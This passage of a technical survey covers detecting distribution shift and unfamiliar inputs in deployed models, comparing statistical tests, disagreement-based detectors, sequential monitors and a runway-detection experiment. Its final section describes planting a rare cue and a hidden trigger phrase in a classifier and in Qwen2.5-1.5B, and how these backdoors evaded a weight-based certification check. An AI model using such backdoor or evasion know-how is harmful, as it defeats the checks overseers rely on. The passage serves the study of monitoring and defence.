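| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
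| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best overall choice tests the class probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces, so it needs no extra model. It can miss a shift that changes the images but not those probabilities.

With 100 images, the KS test on class probabilities detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were hard to detect even in big batches. Their detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

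With ten class probabilities and a large reference sample, the KS statistic must exceed about 1.73/√n to signal a shift in a batch of n inputs, which is 0.17 for 100 inputs. Altering a tenth of the inputs can move the true shares by at most 0.10, so the test rarely detects such a shift in batches smaller than about 300.

With large batches, the tests also detect differences that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of the MNIST digits and traced it to slightly rotated sixes. They took the images that the domain classifier was most confident were new, obtained their true labels, checked the model's accuracy on them, and judged the difference harmless. This method still requires some labels, but far fewer than checking the whole batch.

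### Classifiers trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test for shifts that matter to a particular model. Detectron comes close to a practical version of the earlier definition, under which an input is unsafe if two functions that fit the training data give different outputs for it.

1. Detectron trains a new classifier of the same kind as the deployed one. It rewards the new classifier for fitting the training labels and for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch. Disagreeing on the entire batch earns less than getting one more training example right.
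2. It removes the inputs on which the two disagree and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. The statistic is the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
3. It does the same with 100 held-out samples of the same size from the original source. If the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of these samples, Detectron raises an alarm.

The comparison in step 3 is essential because a flexible network can be trained to disagree on almost any input. In the experiments, classifiers trained for too long disagreed on nearly every input, old or new. A second version of Detectron replaces the share with the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities, which is high when those probabilities are spread across classes.

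D3M, the method in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), avoids the retraining. It learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer, draws many alternative sets of predictions from it, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Once in use, it needs neither the training data nor any new training.

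Each cell in the table gives the share of shifted batches detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method and false-alarm limit | Photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Heart disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on class probabilities, 5% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement, 5% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy, 5% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
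| D3M, 10% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

Detectron nearly always detected the shift from ten slides from a new hospital. The comparison that makes D3M look competitive in its paper allows D3M a 10% limit on false alarms, while the figures for rival methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% limit. It also omits the entropy version of Detectron. On the heart records, D3M's detection rate for batches of 20 averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs.

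All the shifts in the table reduce accuracy, so the table cannot show whether the tests ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues examined this using hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the data it was run on, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

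The disagreement test also shares a weakness with the definition it is based on. It raises no alarm when all the classifiers that fit the training data make the same mistake.

### Tests that run without end

An operator who runs a 5% test every day on unchanged data has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 79% chance within 30 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable. Making each test stricter can bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%, but it makes real shifts harder to detect.

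Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each new input, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the input's conformal p-value p. For example, the factor 1.5 − p is larger for small p-values, which belong to unusual inputs. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. If every new input is extremely unusual, each factor is close to 1.5 and the wealth passes 100 after 12 inputs.

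The original version of this test adds each new score to the reference set. After a shift, the set fills up with scores from shifted inputs, so later shifted inputs start to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses tests that keep the reference set fixed and add a penalty for the error in estimating the reference distribution from a limited sample.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact odds of each new rank given the earlier ones. For example, nine reference scores leave ten gaps where a new score can fall, so the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, that gap is probably wide, and the chance that the second score also lands there rises to 2 in 11. Betting against these odds keeps the limit on false alarms valid.

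WATCH, a system built by Prinster and colleagues, uses two bets to decide what kind of change has happened. One bet uses only the inputs, while the other uses the model's errors and therefore needs labels. If the inputs shift mildly, WATCH reweights its reference scores to match the new mix and continues monitoring. An alarm from the error bet alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, as when a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children. An alarm from both bets suggests that the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to help, as when a hospital applies the model to much older patients.

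### Detecting harm with few labels or none

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests the model's error directly. The monitor computes an upper limit on the error rate in held-out data and a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The method assumes only that the inputs are independent and the loss is bounded. In a test on altered images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although that change would probably trouble people least.

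Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to react to late changes. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 25%, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points above the initial rate. The average passes 10% only after another 334 inputs, even if we know the error rates exactly. If the jump comes after 10,000 inputs, it takes another 3,334 inputs. Starting a new test at every step would avoid the delay, but the guarantee would then cover only the average time until a false alarm.

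Labels often arrive late or not at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict which inputs the deployed model will get badly wrong, then track the share of inputs it flags. The method's limit on false alarms holds only if the second model's false flags do not become more common after deployment, which nobody can check without labels.

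On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The artificial shifts were easier to detect because they were counted as harmful only if the same test would have raised an alarm when run on the true errors.

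*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many from another model to estimate a deployed model's error rate. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs with true labels, they imply 7%, but the real rate is 12%. The monitor adds the missing 5 points to the 8% and estimates 13%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the other model is, so the limit on false alarms needs no assumption about that model's quality.

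In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs arrived at each step.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the test. The combined method saved a useful but modest 30 to 40 steps. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

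No label-free test can detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a strike doubles flight delays but schedules stay the same, a model that predicts delays from schedules will have the same inputs and outputs as before. A small, steady supply of true labels is therefore worth collecting even if a label-free monitor is already running.

### Tracing an alarm to its features

After an alarm, someone has to find out what is wrong with the input. *ExTuNe* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) does this for conformance constraints by resetting features to their training means. If resetting a feature alone removes the violation, its responsibility is 1. If resetting it removes the violation only after at least M other features have been reset, its responsibility is 1/(M + 1).

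In the paper's example, the constraint requires 2A₁ + 4A₂ + 7A₃ + 5A₄ + 4A₅ to lie between −3 and 3, and every mean is zero. The input (6, −5, 2, 3, 2) gives 12 − 20 + 14 + 15 + 8 = 29. Resetting any one attribute to its mean leaves the sum out of bounds. Resetting A₄ lowers the sum to 14, and resetting A₁ as well lowers it to 2, so A₁ has a responsibility of ½.

Oddly, the definition gives A₂ a responsibility of 1/5, even though its contribution of −20 pulls the sum towards the bounds. This is because if we reset the other four features, the sum is −20, and only resetting A₂ can bring it within the bounds.

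Resetting to the mean also works poorly when the constraint is a relation between features. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and a fault turns (1, 2) into (1, 5). Resetting x₁ to 2 gives (2, 5) and resetting x₂ to 4 gives (1, 4), and both violate x₂ = 2x₁. Each feature gets ½, although only x₂ is wrong. We cannot tell from the relation alone which feature is wrong.

Finding the smallest set of resets is computationally hard, so ExTuNe starts with the features that contribute most to the violation and may miss a cause. To rank features over many inputs, it weights each feature's responsibility by the size of the violation and sums over the inputs. In a demonstration, it learned constraints from people without cardiovascular disease and applied them to people with it. It ranked blood pressure first, followed by weight, cholesterol and smoking. These are known risk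 factors, but the paper does not measure how often ExTuNe finds the true cause of a violation.

### What each response costs

Recent detectors of harmful shifts don't include rules for what to do after an alarm, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). The drawbacks of each possible response depend heavily on how many alarms are false, so we can compare the responses using the base-rate example, which has 950 true alarms and 4,950 false ones.

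Rejecting every flagged input denies an answer to 4,950 acceptable cases. The people denied answers may be those whom the training data left out. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm when given pictures of other people. They warn that patients may receive worse care if their hospital cannot use a model because they differ from the patients in the training data.

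Passing flagged inputs to a person keeps the service running. If each case takes five minutes, the 5,900 flags take 492 hours, 412 of them spent on false alarms. People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention. In a self-driving car, one of the applications Fariha and colleagues discuss, the driver has to take over at once, so a false alarm is itself a risk.

A simpler backup system costs less but is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the main model is right on 95% of acceptable inputs and 40% of violating ones, and the backup is right on 85% of both. Switching to the backup on every alarm prevents about 428 errors among the true alarms but causes 495 among the false ones, so the monitor makes the whole system slightly worse. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, switching would cause only 99 errors, far fewer than it prevents. The input may also violate the backup's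 own preconditions.

An alarm for a whole batch can justify measures that take more work. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a detailed audit, retraining, or a shadow deployment, in which a new model runs alongside the old one without affecting decisions. The choice should depend on the cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the features. They recreate the observed changes in older data with known labels, then estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally made both estimates more accurate.

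The distinction matters because retraining can hide a fault. If flight durations start to arrive in hours instead of minutes, a retrained model may be fitted to durations in hours. It will then fail when someone corrects the units.

### How retraining moves the precondition

Retraining needs labels for the flagged inputs, computing time and a new round of tests. It also changes what the model assumes. In the doubling example, adding the input (1, 5) with its true label, 3, leaves 3·x₁ as the only linear function that fits. Every input is then safe, so x₂ = 2·x₁ is no longer a precondition. A flexible network would learn much less from one example, since it could fit (1, 5) and still behave unpredictably at (1, 8).

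If the engineers also recompute the conformance constraints, the new bounds can still differ from the range of inputs the model has learned to handle. Suppose x₂ − 2·x₁ is 0 in the old rows and 3 in the new ones. If the new rows make up less than 1/17 of the table, about 6%, they lie more than 4σ from the mean, so the monitor keeps flagging inputs like them even though the model can now handle them. At exactly 1/17, the bounds run from about −2.6 to 3. The monitor then accepts the new rows, but it also accepts inputs with a difference of −2, which are unlike any row in the table.

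The 1/17 threshold does not depend on how far the new rows lie from the old ones. A process that automatically recomputes the constraints from recent inputs, without anyone checking them, will therefore end up accepting any constant error that affects more than 6% of the rows.

The thresholds also need resetting, using a held-out random sample of the inputs the model now receives. The flagged cases are the most likely to have labels already, but their scores are unusually high, so a threshold based on them would be too high to catch much.

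## Testing whether violations predict errors

Anyone buying or auditing a monitor should ask whether the model is wrong more often on the inputs the monitor flags than on the rest, and by how much. The flight-delay experiment gives only part of the answer because it set no alarm threshold. A full answer requires labelled inputs and four counts: correct predictions on flagged inputs, wrong predictions on flagged inputs, correct predictions on accepted inputs, and wrong predictions on accepted inputs.

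### Measures and baselines

The table applies three imaginary monitors to the same 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong flagged | Right flagged | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, accepted | F1, right predictions as positives | F1, wrong predictions as positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | None flagged | 10% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Flags a random tenth | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 10% |
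| Informative | 60 | 90 | 40% | 4.7% | 92.6% | 48% |

If correct predictions count as positives, as they did in DeepInfer's published scores, the monitor that never flags anything has 100% recall and the highest F1, while the random and informative monitors both have 90% recall.

Violations predict errors if flagged predictions are wrong more often than accepted ones. With the informative monitor, 40% of flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 4.7% of accepted ones. These rates depend on how often the model errs overall, so it also helps to report the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the informative monitor catches 60% of errors, compared with 10% for random flagging.

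If the threshold is adjustable, we can plot the error rate against coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, did this for a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most. It was wrong on 29% of messages when it answered all of them, on 23% when it answered the 70% that a monitor rated safest, and on 19% when it answered half. The 30% rated least safe must therefore have had an error rate of about 43%. The area under this curve, called AURC, is lower for better systems, but a more accurate model also lowers the curve, so we can use AURC to compare monitors fairly only if they are applied to the same model.

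Every report also needs two baselines. The first never flags a prediction, which gives the error rate that the monitor has to improve on. The second flags the predictions the model is least confident in, and comparing the monitor with it shows whether a separate monitor is worth building. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the second in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), after finding that the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class tends to be higher when the classifier is right.

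They also found that this probability poorly estimates the chance that a prediction is right. Ahmed and colleagues rejected confidence scores for the same reason, but a threshold works as long as less accurate predictions get lower scores. For example, if predictions scored 0.99 are right 90% of the time and those scored 0.8 are right half the time, both scores are too high, but flagging everything below 0.9 still removes the less accurate group.

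The confidence baseline is hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods on image classifiers with ordinary test images, corrupted images and new classes, and no published method beat the baseline across all these conditions. Three of the methods failed to generalize to datasets more complex than those their inventors had used. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews later work and reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that no single score performed best on medical images under distribution shift.

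### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs but don't determine whether the model gets them wrong. Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters in 54 scenarios. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, and used two networks for each pairing. Of the nine unfamiliar sets, three had new classes, three had altered images and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

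The simulated perfect detector flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even on images from new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

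The figure for new classes depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images, as theirs did on one dataset. If half of all inputs belong to new classes, a perfect detector of new classes catches 94% of the network's errors. If only 1% do, which may be more typical of a system in use, it catches 14%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting errors or unfamiliar images. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. The researchers chose each adjustable threshold to maximize F1 on the test data, which an operator could not do, so the comparison shows the best the scores can achieve. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts their proposal to judge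 monitors by the model's errors.

Monitors can also catch slightly more errors when they are built only from training images the network classifies correctly. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a box around all the training activations can stretch a long way to include such outliers. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. The gain was consistent across scenarios.

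#### Failing at their own task

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that monitors built on a classifier are often bad even at spotting unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier may have discarded the information that distinguishes them. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between activations separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

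The paper estimates the best possible result by training a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although the unfamiliar images would not be available for training a real monitor. On the hardest image set, the classifier's AUC was more than five points below perfect, even with activations from the largest network. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

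Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Across 14 networks, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Networks were also uncertain about familiar images that show several objects, and confidence scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Some of these failures matter less if the aim is to catch errors. A network may well mislabel a picture of several objects, so flagging it can be useful. In another test, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same kind of task and the same three labels, so the model may be right on most of those examples.

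The usual remedies have drawbacks too. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers cut its accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble the novel inputs the network sees later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

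Perfect knowledge of the training distribution would not solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves of the same width, centered at 0 and 2 respectively. Flagging the values least likely under the familiar curve flags both tails and gives an AUC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

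#### The case for caution

The reply to both criticisms is that an unfamiliar input deserves caution even when the model's answer is right. In the doubling example, the function 3·x₁ is right at (1, 5), but nothing in the training data favoured it over x₁ + x₂. Testers can also measure errors only on kinds of input that have labels, so a monitor that catches those errors may still miss errors on other kinds. Dario and colleagues call this caution a precautionary principle, and they accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images are rare in practice.

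The argument is strongest when the operator has a safe alternative, such as a pilot who can land without the system. It gets weaker as the share of harmless unfamiliar inputs grows, because each rejection leaves the operator without the model's output. It also assumes that the monitor detects the dangerous inputs. The runway experiment gives some evidence on whether it does.

### The runway experiment

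Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 images, each showing one of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together.

They monitored the three conditions that the paper distinguishes.

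- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the declared ranges.
- The training-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The model-scope monitor is a box monitor on the detector's last layer, built from correct detections in training.

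The paper reports three safety measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain counts the errors that a monitor rejects, residual hazard counts those it lets through, and availability cost counts the correct predictions it rejects. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 20.2%. The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways, which would put errors at 21.9% or more, so the two figures don't quite agree.

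With all three monitors, the safety gain was 9.7% and the availability cost 31.1%. The table converts the published figures into error rates.

| Monitors | Images flagged | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, accepted | Errors caught | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Training distribution | 19.1% | 21% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
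| Model scope | 10.6% | 38% | 18% | 20% | 8% |
| Operating conditions and training distribution | 34.9% | 21% | 20% | 37% | 34% |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 27.7% | 27% | 18% | 37% | 25% |
| Training distribution and model scope | 27.3% | 26% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 18% | 48% | 39% |

Only the model-scope monitor clearly predicts errors. It flagged about 88 errors, whereas the same number of random flags would have caught about 47. The operating-conditions monitor flagged about 102 errors, compared with 92 expected from random flags, and the training-distribution monitor flagged about 91, compared with 85. Chance alone could explain both differences.

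The three monitors' combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. The paper concludes from this that they complement each other, but random alarms would add up in much the same way. Three unrelated monitors with the same individual detection rates would together catch 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% observed. Adding the other two monitors to the model-scope monitor flags another 30% of the images, and the model is wrong on 18.9% of those. Its error rate on all the images that the model-scope monitor accepted is 18.1%, so the extra flags are little better than random.

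The experiment also lacks the confidence baseline. The team used the detector's confidence scores to decide which detections to keep, with a cutoff of 0.695, but did not try flagging images by those scores.

#### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then changed the brightness of the test images or added blur, fog or noise, at three levels of severity. The table shows how the training-distribution monitor responded in selected cases.

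| Images | Detector's error rate | Images flagged | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 31% | 41% |
| Fog, severe | 29% | 95% | 30% | 23% |
| Noise, light | 32% | 99.8% | 32% | Almost none accepted |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 82% | None accepted |

The precautionary argument works well for severe noise, because the monitor rejects every image and the detector would have failed on most of them. Severe fog is much less harmful, but the monitor still rejects 95% of the images, most of which the detector gets right. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubles while the monitor flags no more images than usual. The number of flags can therefore show that the images have changed, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the change does.

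The monitor was no better at picking out individual errors. In six of the 15 corrupted sets, it rejected all or nearly all the images. In six of the other nine sets, the images it rejected had a lower error rate than those it accepted.

Under severe noise, the detector was also wrong less often on images the model-scope monitor flagged (36%) than on those the monitor accepted (89%). This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway and reports nothing.

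### When detection cannot be learned

Better engineering might improve all these results, but some limits apply to any monitor. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied learners that are trained only on familiar inputs and must then recognize unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if a single learner's error approaches the lowest possible for every permitted input distribution as the training data grow.

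Telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones is not learnable if the two can overlap and the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown. Suppose familiar values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3, so values between 1 and 2 can be either. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting values in the shared range as familiar causes errors on 5% of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training data look the same in both cases, so no learner can choose the right rule in both.

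The difficulty remains under AUC, a score that does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. The extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves a similar result for AUC when the unfamiliar inputs may come from different distributions, each overlapping the familiar one in a different place.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of detectors with limited capacity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the limit doesn't help. A finite sample always leaves gaps between its points, and the sample is consistent with either familiar or unfamiliar inputs falling in those gaps.

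Extra assumptions make the task learnable again. If a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a monitor can safely accept anything within that distance of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour check like those used in chemistry. If the familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a continuous distribution, the monitor can accept any input inside the convex hull of the training data, though no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution.

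Detection is also learnable with a large enough fully connected network if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantee holds only as the training data grow without limit, so it is of little practical use with that many possible inputs.

These theorems are about detecting whether an input is familiar, so they don't rule out monitors that learn to predict errors from labelled failures. They also don't cover the batch tests in the previous section, which use inputs collected after deployment. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

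#### Models that look identical before deployment

Shakhovska and colleagues prove a limit on checks that use only a model's predictions. If a feature v is zero in all the data used to certify a model, then a model that ignores v and an otherwise identical one that gives v a large weight produce the same outputs on that data. They therefore have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence on it, and no test based on those outputs can distinguish them. Similarly, no input that satisfies the doubling rule can distinguish 3·x₁ from x₁ + x₂. In a simulation where v became active in deployment, the model that ignored v was right on 82% of inputs, and the one that gave it a weight of 8 was right on 41%.

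The theorem assumes that the check uses inputs from the certification distribution and doesn't examine the model's internals. The proof constructs one pair of models, so it doesn't show that deployed models often contain such a weight. A second theorem extends the result to features that are almost always close to zero, for which the two models' predictions differ only slightly.

In deployment, a conformance constraint on v would have a standard deviation of zero, so it would flag the first input with v = 1 without access to the model. It would also flag that input for the sound model, which handles it correctly. Before deployment, a tester can set v to 1 and see whether the output changes.

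A tester can also examine the weights, as Shakhovska and colleagues prefer. Their check compares a model's reliance on each feature with a reference profile and allows a drift of up to 0.20. They tested it on the Telegram classifier by planting a rare cue in the training messages. With the strongest attack, adding the cue to other messages fooled the classifier 88% of the time. Its accuracy on matching validation data rose from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier. The drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the check's limit.

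The check did worse on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the team had fine-tuned with a hidden trigger phrase. The phrase appeared in 20% of one class's training examples, and adding it to new messages made the model misclassify them 99% of the time. The team ran the check on ordinary messages, which never contain the phrase, and found no sign of the trigger. A tester who added the phrase would see its effect on the output, but would first have to know or guess the phrase.
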